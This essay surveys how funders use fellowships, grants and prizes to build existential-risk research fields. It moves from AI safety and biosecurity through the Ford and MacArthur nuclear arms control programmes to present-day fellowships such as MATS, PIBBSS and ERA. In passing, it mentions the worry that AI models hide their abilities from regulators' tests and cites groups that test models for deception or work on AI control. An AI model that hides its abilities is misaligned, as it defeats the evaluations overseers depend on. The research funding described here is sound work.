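# Fellowships, grants and prizes in building research communities on existential risk

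## Existential risk research and three ways of paying for it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2002, when he wrote of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2020 Toby Ord, then his colleague at Oxford, shortened this to risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts his version. Both definitions mention potential so that they also cover futures with survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

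Catastrophic risk is a wider term. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it for harm on the scale of several million deaths, or for severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset. A flu that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but almost certainly not an existential one. Researchers mostly study the two risks together, partly because a lesser disaster can make an existential one more likely. Ord calls anything that does this an existential risk factor.

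Methodical study of existential risks is only about two decades old. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) list the field's aims as identifying the risks, mapping their possible causes and understanding the ethics. They worked in the field themselves, at the Oxford and Cambridge centres, and wanted it to be more diverse. Astrophysicist Martin Rees, philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Cambridge centre in 2012, according to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019).

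The literature is just as mixed. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic bibliometric analysis of it, reports that yearly output rose from about ten documents in 2010 to over 150 by 2023. Jehn and colleagues grouped the documents by how much their reference lists overlap and found ten clusters, including artificial intelligence, pandemics, climate change, governance, food security and the field's philosophical foundations. Researchers in different clusters may not have read each other's work.

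### Why technical and policy researchers need each other

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of very large AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Assessing that threshold takes both machine learning researchers, who can judge whether training computation tracks danger, and lawyers, who can judge whether a court can apply the rule and whether a company can evade it. The technical answer can change when somebody finds a way to train with less computation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, still describes the bill as likely many policymakers' first exposure to the core topics of AI governance.

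Biosecurity has a similar case in mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but cells use only one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to detect it because they recognise microbes largely by molecular shape. Biologists can say which laboratory steps lead towards such a cell. But single mirror-image molecules are useful in drug research, so a rule against making the cell has to leave that research alone, and writing it takes someone who knows how research funders, regulators and treaties work. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* lists mirror-life policy alongside home-made cleanrooms and demonstrations for policymakers of what AI can do in biology.

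Even hardware projects quickly raise policy questions. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), also funds biosecurity. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a four-part plan: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that resist airborne infection, detection that works without knowing the pathogen in advance, and rapid medical countermeasures. Engineers can design the respirators, but stockpiling enough of them depends on budgets and procurement rules.

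### A person, a project or a result

A funder that wants people who study existential risk to work together can support them in three ways. Before the work is done, it can offer a fellowship, which gives a person money, mentoring and the company of peers for a fixed time, or a grant, which funds a project. It can also offer a prize, which rewards a result after the work is finished.

Suppose Ruth is a machine learning researcher two years into a postdoc. She knows a lot about AI models and suspects they can hide abilities from the tests a regulator would rely on, but she knows nothing about regulators.

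If Ruth wins a six-month research fellowship, she gets a stipend, a mentor and a desk near other fellows, some of whom may be lawyers. She can drop her question in the third week for a better one, because the funder chose to support her rather than a particular project. A placement fellowship would instead put her in a government office or a legislature, where the office's needs would set much of her work. If the research fellowship produces nothing, the funder loses the stipend, while Ruth loses six months of academic publishing and possibly her job. Her loss may be larger relative to what she owns.

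A grant requires more thought at the start. Ruth has to settle the question, write a budget and, if the funder wants policy relevance, perhaps recruit a law professor. The money comes before the result, so the funder bears most of the financial loss if her idea is wrong. Ruth bears the work of applying, which can add up across a whole field. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications for 12 awards, or about one award for every forty applications. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology won $600,000 to study whether anyone could verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty. Because this is a feasibility study, a finding that verification is impossible would also be a good result.

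Prizes reverse the order. A recognition prize rewards work already done, and Ruth can hardly plan her year around one, though the existence of such prizes may make the subject look more respectable to her head of department. A contest announces its question in advance, and so it can change what she works on. Roughly, she should enter if

pV + b > c

where p is her chance of winning, V the prize, b whatever she gains even if she loses (a paper, practice, new contacts) and c the cost of her time. Say the prize is $50,000, her chance is one in twenty, and the work would take three months that she values at $15,000. The prize is then worth $2,500 to her on average, and the side benefits have to be worth more than $12,500. If she already has most of the answer in a drawer, c is small and she enters. If she must give up a salary to compete, she probably stays out. The funder can simply keep its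 money if nobody delivers, which means that the entrants carry nearly all the risk. Contests should therefore favour people with secure jobs, or with results that are nearly finished.

Paying people beforehand doesn't remove their fear of what happens afterwards. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote a post urging more people to go into "capacity building", which means recruiting and training others for the field. One commenter replied that people hold back because it doesn't feel like a real career, and proposed insuring them with a stipend of 2,000 to 5,000 a month for five years if they try it, fail and can't find another decent job. The commenter expected few payouts, which may be right for people who are already well connected but is harder to believe for newcomers.

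A grant to organisers can also pay for researchers' fellowships. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project by some students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research fellowship whose first cohort had five fellows. One person may also receive both a grant and a fellowship. Marius Hobbhahn, whose story Bergal includes, began AI safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant, paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

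### What it takes to form a community

A funder could buy a hundred good papers and leave no community behind. Community formation means change in five things:

- Entry: who comes into the field, and from what training.
- Retention: who is still there some years later.
- Ties: who works with whom.
- Shared problems: which questions people from different disciplines take up in common.
- Standing: how outsiders, such as other scientists and officials, regard the work.

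In theory, fellowships should mostly affect entry and ties, grants should affect ties when they call for partners, contests should affect shared problems, and recognition prizes should affect standing. Whether they do is an empirical question, and some of the five are much easier to observe than others.

Entry looks like the easy one, since programmes count their alumni. What a funder wants to know, though, is the counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours suggests supposing that the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join. That would be worth nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is a supposition, and the answer moves in direct proportion to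 it. At 1% it is ten careers. (Surveys that ask people what brought them in are one way to narrow this down.)

A field can have plenty of money and still lack standing. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* says that Coefficient Giving has made over $290 million in biosecurity grants, with a special concern for engineered pandemics, but that nobody has a good measure of how many experts share that concern. It calls for a survey that doesn't select for people who are already worried. A commenter objected that virologists wouldn't be especially good at judging the part of the risk that comes from AI. That seems fair about forecasting the risk, but it matters less for standing, because virologists' opinion of the work affects who will collaborate on it, even if that opinion is wrong.

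Ties between researchers are the easiest thing to misjudge. Work is cross-disciplinary when people from different fields use each other's methods or results, not merely when they share a funder. In the first half of 2025, Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, listed grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks" for AI safety bootcamps, management consulting, a conference and a fellowship programme at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. The list doesn't show whether any of the recipients have ever spoken to each other. A better test is to ask what would change if one party left. Ruth's partnership with the law professor would be real if she had redesigned her experiments because he told her what a regulator can legally demand from a company, but superficial if her experiments would stay the same without him.

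Some of the nuclear awards look promising on this test, though titles are weak evidence. The peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground is working with CulturePulse to model the reduction of nuclear dangers, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison has a project that combines models of nuclear war's effects with diplomatic engagement.

### How many people, and how much money

In 2017, two years after the first large AI safety grant call, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 there were over a thousand, by 80,000 Hours' count. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a similar total, with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in his estimate for 2022. If his estimates are right, non-technical work has grown much faster and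 now involves nearly as many people as technical work.

He listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. One noticed that he kept raising his figures for past years as he discovered people he had missed, and inferred that he was probably undercounting by 50 to 100%. For technical work, that would mean 900 to 1,200 people. BlueDot's alumni figure also suggests an undercount. If nearly 1,000 people from one course provider hold full-time AI safety roles, a total of 1,100 for the whole field is hard to believe, unless the two counts define a role differently.

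By any of these counts, the field is tiny compared with the industry it studies. Olson (2026) thought, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US job postings for AI developers since 2010. The number of postings is not the number of people employed, but no adjustment for that would close so large a gap.

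Funding has grown faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. It gave $46 million to technical AI safety in 2024 but $157 million in 2025, through more than 200 grants. Its capacity-building team, which now works mostly on AI, gave away over $150 million that year with a staff that Bergal puts at 11. The largest funder therefore spends about as much on recruiting and connecting people as on technical research. Individual awards vary widely in size. BlueDot received $25.6 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures, while the Chicago fellowship programme received about $245,000.

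Much of this funding goes into training researchers. Kairos and Constellation, which run such programmes, estimate that around 2,000 AI safety research fellows will train in 2026, but only around 300 non-research fellows. The research fellows alone would outnumber everyone McAleese counted. "Research" may well include some legal and policy research, so this isn't simply a split between engineers and policy people. The shortage is of people to run things. 80,000 Hours reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run it.

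Biosecurity, by contrast, has plenty of money for related work but few people working on the worst cases. US biodefence spending grew from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, and one 2024 estimate put world spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks at around $130 billion. Very little of that targets pandemics that could end civilisation. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says about 160 people work full time on existential biological risk but gives no source, so the figure is best read as low hundreds at most. Pivotal, which runs research fellowships, has now started one in biodefence, and BlueDot is trying out another for people who might found organisations.

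Private money has been leaving the nuclear risk field. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the MacArthur Foundation gave $104 million to 87 organisations from 2014, then planned a final three-year, $30 million round before its exit. The consortium's 12 awards in January 2026 came to $5.44 million. On the same day, Carnegie announced awards to 20 organisations, including funding for an accelerator programme for new nuclear security professionals (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026). BlueDot's one grant was larger than the consortium's and Carnegie's awards combined. The consortium has since opened a second call, with awards of $50,000 to $1 million, and Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026) lists expert talent among the areas it will fund.

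## How foundations built a nuclear arms control community

Two American foundations once set out to create the expert talent that nuclear funders want again in 2026. The Ford Foundation began this work in 1973 and the MacArthur Foundation in 1984, so enough time has passed to follow some of their fellows through whole careers and to see what happened when the money went elsewhere. Unfortunately, most of the people who have told this history either gave or received the money.

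### Ford's search for successors

Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, went to the first Pugwash conference in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to talk about nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s he was worried that the people who knew most about arms control all belonged to the Second World War generation, and he couldn't see who would take over from them. McGeorge Bundy, who had been a dean at Harvard and then President Kennedy's national security adviser, had the same worry. As president of the Ford Foundation since 1966, he also had the means to act on it.

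According to Harvard legend, the two men came up with the idea of the university arms control centre over martinis in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched it on a napkin. Steven Miller, who pieced together the history of the Harvard centre, enjoys the story but doesn't vouch for it. In 1973, on the advice of consultants Bundy had brought together, Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard got $3 million and used it to set up what is now the Belfer Center. Cornell got $400,000 over five years, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a graduate institute in Geneva also received first-round grants.

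Bundy made the programme a personal priority, bypassed the foundation's usual procedures and, instead of holding an open competition, approached a few universities he thought capable of leading the field. This was fast, and it favoured people he already trusted. In the Kennedy years he had opposed informal meetings between American and Soviet scientists proposed by Leo Szilard, a brilliant physicist who was hard to control. At Ford he funded such meetings once Doty's more established circle was running them.

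Harvard's centre had 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and 21 research fellows in its second. Over the next quarter of a century more than 400 passed through, or about 16 a year. That is good evidence that people entered the field, though some would surely have entered it without Ford's funding, and the total doesn't show how many stayed. The careers of famous alumni don't settle how much difference the centres made either. William Perry, who with Ashton Carter is one of two secretaries of defence often credited to the Harvard and Stanford centres, had already run weapons research at the Pentagon before he went to Stanford.

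The chemist Franklin Long founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, three years before Ford's money arrived. For its first project, physicists and political scientists used open sources to work out what the American air war in Indochina had done to civilians and the land. They opposed the war, yet American military academies were still assigning their book decades later. The project may be the clearest example of cross-disciplinary work in this history, but it didn't result from Ford's programme. Ford's money mostly helped Cornell continue its work, including a weekly seminar that still meets.

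### MacArthur and the "rude questions"

MacArthur's programme grew out of the interest of one board member, Jerome Wiesner, who had been a science adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. He recruited Ruth Adams, who had edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for many years, to run it. Like Doty, she had attended the first Pugwash conference.

The diagnosis had changed a little since 1973. Kennette Benedict, who later directed the programme, recalls in Benedict, Platz and Schlater's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* that many young people had avoided international security after Vietnam because they were fed up with American policy. Those who remained thought mainly about deterrence. The field was short of people and, in her view, stuck. Wiesner hoped graduate students and postdocs would ask "rude questions" and force their elders to answer them.

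MacArthur looked for such people in three ways. It paid for fellowships at major universities. To reach scholars elsewhere, it funded the Social Science Research Council, which runs fellowship competitions. It also gave research and writing grants directly to individuals, including journalists, activists and independent analysts, who had no department to apply through.

The sums were large for the field. According to The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift*, the first round of a $25 million programme gave Harvard $750,000 over three years and supported 24 other American institutions. Harvard planned to spend $300,000 each on graduate research and a new society of fellows, and the rest on a journal. Adams said the year's awards doubled private funding for academic work in the area. In her seven years as director, she helped give away $133 million to 655 recipients, an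 average of about $200,000. Recipients included Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and others who worked in anthropology, sociology and literature.

The council's fellowships lasted two years, at either the dissertation or the postdoctoral stage. Fellows had to take training that added a new competence to the skills of their own discipline and allowed a significant departure from their earlier work. A political scientist who studied alliances might learn enough physics to follow an argument about missile defence, or enough anthropology to do fieldwork among the people whose security was at stake. The rules appear in the 1994 issue of the council's bulletin that opens with Heginbotham's *Rethinking International Scholarship* (1994). The 1995 call, reprinted in *Announcements* (1995), had no citizenship or residency requirement and accepted postdoctoral applicants up to ten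 years after their doctorates.

This kind of cross-disciplinary work requires the fellow to become partly competent in the other field, enough to read its literature without help. That is more demanding than giving a lawyer and a physicist offices on the same corridor. It is also slow, and a hiring committee in a young scholar's own discipline may not count the time she spends on it.

The council also offered grants for small workshops that would test established assumptions about peace and security. Only people who had already received money from MacArthur's peace programme could start one. This rule probably strengthened ties among former fellows by giving them a reason to meet again. But it was poorly suited to testing assumptions, since the outsiders most likely to challenge them had to wait for an invitation.

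Nobody seems to have published an evaluation comparing the council's fellows with the applicants it narrowly turned down, which is roughly what it would take to find out whether the training worked. The available evidence is testimony. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, Heather Williams, who directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at a Washington think tank, says a MacArthur grant supported her doctoral work and strongly influenced her choice of career. Bonnie Jenkins did research at Harvard with MacArthur support and became an undersecretary of state for arms control. The foundation chose which careers to mention, so these examples may not be typical.

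A more unusual project is a better example of a grant supporting work that might not have happened otherwise. In the 1980s MacArthur paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and take measurements with Soviet colleagues, to learn how inspectors might monitor such weapons. John Holdren, then on MacArthur's board and later President Obama's science adviser, doubts that anyone else would have funded it. His place on the board may have biased him, but the project was so unusual that he may well be right.

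### Adler's argument, and what it can't show

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) is the best-known scholarly case for the influence of arms control experts. He calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share values, methods and a policy aim, and whose advice policymakers use.

His argument starts from the fact that no leader had ever seen a war between two nuclear powers. Leaders' expectations of such a war, and of attempts to control it, had to come from theories and models, which a small group of American scientists and strategists supplied. One central idea was that if each side can still retaliate after being attacked, neither gains by attacking first. Even a good defence against missiles can therefore be dangerous, because it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate and so gives that side a reason to build more missiles or to fire early.

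According to Adler, the American government adopted the experts' ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, partly through contacts between scientists. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the very defences that the experts considered dangerous.

The treaty came a year before Ford's $4.5 million and twelve years before MacArthur's programme, so the community in Adler's account is the older generation that Doty was afraid of losing. Ford had paid for some of its work, including an arms control study group of Harvard and MIT faculty in the early 1960s. The government had paid for much more of it. The RAND Corporation, for example, where several of the leading strategists worked, began as a project of the US Army Air Forces. Adler gives good reason to think that such a community can change what governments do, but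 his case comes too early to show whether a foundation can produce the next one by paying for fellowships.

Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, argues that these communities have degrees of influence and that researchers should look inside them to explain why some are stronger than others. By that standard the community of the 1980s is hard to judge, because some of its members went into government while others organised against it. Physicists at the University of Illinois and at Cornell, where some physicists had MacArthur funding, led a boycott of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence plan better known as Star Wars. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the top 20 American departments had pledged not to work on it.

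MacArthur's aims were also in tension. An epistemic community in Adler's sense gets much of its influence from agreement, because officials hear the same advice from everyone they ask, but Wiesner wanted to fund disagreement. A foundation could reasonably want both, perhaps with disagreement first and common advice later, but a programme that succeeds at one may look like a failure at the other.

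### Did the grants help to dismantle Soviet weapons?

MacArthur's largest claim concerns the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the law that created the program, and Congress passed it in 1991.

According to Benedict, MacArthur had supported work by John Steinbruner, Janne Nolan, Carter and Perry on "cooperative security", the idea that countries should organise their forces so that none of them could easily start a large war. Pasic, in *Foundations in Security*, a review of American funders for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, compares cooperative security to preventive medicine and the older practice of uniting against an aggressor to acute care. MacArthur and other funders also paid for meetings where members of Congress could discuss foreign affairs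 with specialists. At one of these, "around 1992", the experts talked to Nunn and Lugar, and the programme grew out of that conversation.

The date doesn't fit that story, because the law already existed by then. Benedict was recalling events from three decades before, so the meeting may have happened earlier than she remembers. It may instead have shaped how the programme developed after the law passed, which would be a smaller claim.

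Several funders also share the credit. Pasic names Carnegie Corporation as the funder of the Cooperative Security Consortium, the group of scholars and analysts who turned the idea into military policy. He warns that his examples don't identify a sole or even a main funder, so MacArthur may have paid for part of the same work. Carter's base at Harvard would not have existed without Ford. Each of the three foundations could truthfully claim that its money was indispensable, and adding up these claims would count the same result three times.

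The warhead figures are the weakest part of the evidence. Benedict and colleagues credit the Nunn–Lugar programme with deactivating more than 28,000 warheads in Russia and 13,000 in the United States, although its money went to the former Soviet states. The MacArthur Foundation quotes Benedict on a fall from 68,000 warheads to about 12,700, which she thinks might not have happened without the people working on these ideas. But the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a major arms reduction treaty in July 1991, before the Nunn–Lugar law, and the Soviet Union then dissolved. Most of that fall also had other causes, which were probably larger.

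A more modest claim about the foundations' influence holds up better. When the Soviet Union broke up, a few people had already spent years, partly with foundation funding, thinking about how rivals might dismantle weapons together, and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were willing to listen to them. If this work brought the Nunn-Lugar programme forward by even a year, while thousands of warheads sat in a collapsing country, it could have justified the cost of many fellowships, but nobody has shown how long Congress would have taken without it.

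### When the funders left

The end of the Cold War hurt the field's finances. Ford turned towards social justice and education at home. MacArthur kept its research and writing grants until 2005 but widened them to include migration, refugees and sustainability, and it ended its institutional support for Cornell's programme. Pasic cites an analysis of international grantmaking trends by Mary Lord, which found that foundations gave less for peace, security and international affairs even as their total giving rose. He adds that some of the decline may only be relabelling, since funders had begun to count the environment and human rights as security.

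Heginbotham, then vice president of the Social Science Research Council, saw the change from the recipients' side. He wrote in 1994 that funders were no longer interested in deep knowledge of an adversary and wanted to know how countries build markets, parliaments and courts. He feared that scholars would exhaust themselves defending old programmes instead of adapting them. His own council had already broadened its MacArthur fellowships to cover the security implications of cultural, social, economic and political change worldwide. Fellows could still study nuclear weapons, but the programme no longer centred on them.

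Ford had foreseen that universities might lose interest too. In 1978, with its first grant to Cornell running out, it offered $500,000 towards a permanent endowment if Cornell added $250,000. Cornell also had to give the programme $30,000 a year, rising over time, on top of the endowment's income. The university's president accepted and promised to seek further endowment. Cornell never paid the annual supplement. In 1983 one of its vice presidents conceded in a memo that the university might be "delinquent" and had not sought the extra endowment either, but later appeals to the administration failed. Adjusted for inflation alone, the $30,000 would have been nearly $150,000 a year by 2025. Ford had already handed over its money, and its staff and interests had changed, so nobody was left with both the power and the wish to enforce the terms.

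Cornell did keep a later promise, to take over the cost of a faculty post first funded by MacArthur. In 2002 MacArthur offered to pay for the first years of posts for natural scientists who would teach and research security policy, provided that universities paid for them afterwards. Georgia Tech listed ten universities among the recipients of MacArthur's peace and security grants, including itself, Princeton, Stanford and King's College London. Many recipients used the money for existing posts. Cornell, with its provost's support, created a new one, shared between the peace programme and the department that studies science and technology.

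MacArthur returned to nuclear issues on a larger scale in 2015, with the programme that preceded its final $30 million round of grants. This time it wanted measurable change within a few years. Its 2021 evaluation found that the number of nuclear weapons and of countries holding them had barely changed, and that the international rules restraining them were weaker than at the start. The foundation closed the programme at the end of 2023. Measurable change within a few years is a severe test for a field, and Ford's first centres would have failed it in 1978, when both superpowers were still adding to their arsenals.

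The later grants also show how hard it is for a funder to look beyond the people it knows. In 2015 MacArthur's staff told two scholars, Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher, to turn a project on nuclear disarmament into one on stability with small numbers of weapons. When the foundation later decided to fund a network to rethink deterrence, it chose Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which had received more than $20 million from MacArthur since 1987. Benedict says the network is bringing in new people and ideas. That may be true, but it is still based at the institution that Doty and Bundy built.

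Other funders with different interests partly filled the gap. Foundations linked to the Koch brothers, libertarian industrialists who were sceptical of foreign wars, spent about $25 million on university centres for international security between 2015 and 2019. The Pentagon's Minerva programme funded social science from 2008, including some of the doctoral fellowships that the government-funded United States Institute of Peace (USIP) announced for 2021–22. But public funding proved unsteady too. In 2025 the Trump administration ended Minerva and fired most of USIP's staff.

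In January 2026, Carnegie and the nuclear consortium announced awards totaling about $13.6 million. MacArthur gave roughly $550 million over four decades, which averages nearly the same amount a year, but the new money does not fully replace the earlier funding because a dollar now buys less and other funders were also active in MacArthur's time. Some training has continued. The University of California has run a dissertation fellowship in global security since 1984, and IGCC (2026), the institute that manages it, welcomed another cohort in September, along with two postdoctoral fellows in technology and international security.

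### Which lessons depend on the Cold War

Newer fields face the same uncomfortable problem of timing. Eighteen years passed between Ford's appropriation and the Nunn–Lugar law, and for most of that time a sceptical trustee could have asked what the centres had achieved. But a funder that waits for an emergency will have to hire whoever is available. The council's training rule would also suit newer fields, since any fellowship can require a biologist to learn some law. The Cornell episode suggests that funders should pay grants in instalments, so that a university stands to lose money if it stops contributing.

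Access is harder to copy. Doty and Bundy were dealing with a government that they had both advised and that owned the weapons. Persuading a few dozen officials in Washington and Moscow could produce a treaty. The physicists who boycotted Star Wars had leverage because officials wanted their labour for the programme. A field whose dangerous technology belongs to private companies, or to any competent laboratory, has many more people to persuade.

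Members of newer fields have nonetheless found Adler's work encouraging. A post about *The emergence of cooperation* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, compares his scientists and strategists to the forum's own community. Its author had earlier drawn lessons from Adler for governing military AI. Military AI is probably the closest match to nuclear arms control, because governments are again the buyers and users and can bind each other by treaty. The forum's community is less similar to Adler's experts, who included people who had built the bomb or advised presidents, and officials already had reasons to listen to them.

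## Research fellowships that bring people in from different disciplines

The Social Science Research Council gave its MacArthur fellows two years to learn part of a second discipline. Most research fellowships on risks from AI last three or four months. Hardly anyone can learn law or machine learning from scratch in that time, so an outsider mostly gets a question worth working on, some colleagues, and someone who can vouch for the work afterwards.

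### How an outsider becomes a colleague

Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 summer fellowship at PIBBSS. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with mentors in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Nora and Dusan, who ran the programme that summer, list Weil's move into AI risk among its highlights in *Retrospective* (2024).

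Selection, the first stage of a fellowship, creates few ties. It mainly signals ability, since a fellow who beat hundreds of other applicants can put that on a CV. PIBBSS is a partial exception. Its applicants use the interview rounds to work out a project and find a mentor (PIBBSS, 2026), so even some of those it rejects will have talked an idea through with people in the field.

Matching a fellow with a mentor creates the fellow's first strong tie to the field. In 2023 PIBBSS had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most mentors took one fellow, some took two, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The matches cross disciplines by design, because the mentors work on alignment and the fellows come from other disciplines. Matching a computer scientist with a machine learning mentor would add a person to the field but not a new discipline.

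A shared workspace adds more ties, mostly weaker ones. The PIBBSS fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer and then spent six weeks together in an office in Prague. One fellow reported serious research collaborations with five people and about 30 new contacts they would feel comfortable sending a question. The organisers chose which comments to publish, so this is probably a favourable example. Many of the ties that form in an office are with other newcomers. At the Cambridge fellowship of the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), many of the 2023 fellows rated contact with each other as the most important part of the programme. But ERA acknowledges that most of the networking events it had planned with outside researchers never happened, partly because events are hard to organise in August.

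Acquaintances can become collaborators during the first project. Weil's paper proposed that AI developers should pay for the harm they cause even when they weren't negligent, with punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. A lawyer can design this liability rule alone, but needs people who understand what the systems might do to know which risks it has to cover. PIBBSS also asked fellows for three reports along the way, each including a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and explained why.

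When fellows present their research, they are mostly demonstrating their ability again, this time to a wider audience. A talk can also lead to a new collaboration, but only if people the speaker doesn't already know attend. About 170 people attended the 2023 PIBBSS symposium.

Finally, the people a fellow gets to know can vouch for them to employers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This makes a fellowship valuable to people from other disciplines, but the same reliance on trusted references makes it harder for them to get one. In MATS's own admissions data, references from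 AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind, and an outsider is unlikely to have one.

### MATS and its central review

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) groups its fellows into streams led by individual mentors or small teams. Its winter 2027 fellowship lasts 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and provides $6,400 a month, housing and meals. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and others up to $8,000. More than 80% of fellows who apply for a six- to twelve-month extension get one. In its autumn call, MATS moved to three cohorts a year and opened tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations (MATS, 2026).

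Each MATS stream read its own applications until the summer 2026 cohort, the first with a central review. MATS (2026) published an analysis of the process. About 2,200 people applied to broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy, and took a first test graded by a language model. A language model then scored the materials of those who passed against set criteria, and about 600 people reached the last stage. They chose particular streams only at that point, and the streams' mentors ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants, and put 63 more people on a waiting list.

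A central review should help people with unusual backgrounds, because they no longer need to guess which mentor might want them before anyone has read their work. They still have to score well, though. On the empirical track, the score combined research skills, programming or mathematics, and soft skills, and mentors disagree about how much each matters. Mentors in streams that study the inner workings of models gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those in streams that work on keeping AI systems under control cared more about software engineering and soft skills. MATS now wants to give reviewers separate advisory scores for different kinds of stream.

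The most surprising finding is that fellows' scores on a coding test had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of them over three cohorts, even though the scores were linked to admission. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted applicant had the higher score about 70 to 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

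Selection may explain part of this result. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and someone who got in with a poor coding score probably had some other strength. Test scores and performance can therefore look unrelated among fellows even if the test is a fairly good predictor across all applicants. The rest of the application doesn't predict performance very well either. It explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and those ratings seem to reflect mostly one overall impression of each fellow.

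Average ratings barely moved when MATS centralised part of the process for the cohort before summer 2026, and the analysis came too early to include ratings for the summer fellows. Central review may well be fairer, or save mentors time, but nothing so far shows that it finds better researchers. (It also has one awkward feature. Applicants whose writing looked AI-generated to a detector did worse, although MATS had no explicit rule against it and was itself using a language model to grade them.)

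### ERA and the mixed cohort

At MATS, a fellow's stream largely determines whom they work with. ERA's 2023 programme brought together 24 researchers working on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change in one cohort for eight weeks. They had 34 speaker events, on subjects from arms negotiations to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Anyone could join any reading group, and people from several risk areas came to each one. ERA paid for dinner.

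Fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 but their gain in research skills at 7.1. ERA thinks this is partly because methods differ between projects. Someone working on the theory of AI agents needs different methods training from someone analysing treaties, even if both enjoy the same talk. A biologist who spends an evening discussing arms control also doesn't start using that field's methods. A mixed cohort therefore mostly prepares fellows for work that is cross-disciplinary in the stricter sense.

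The programme has since narrowed its subject to AI. ERA now runs ten-week technical, governance and "technical governance" tracks side by side. Fellows on the technical governance track might ask how a regulator could tell that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or how chip owners could prove what they had computed without revealing private data. Both questions are hard to make sense of without technical and governance knowledge. ERA (2026) argues that "relatively little effort" has gone into training people who can work on these questions.

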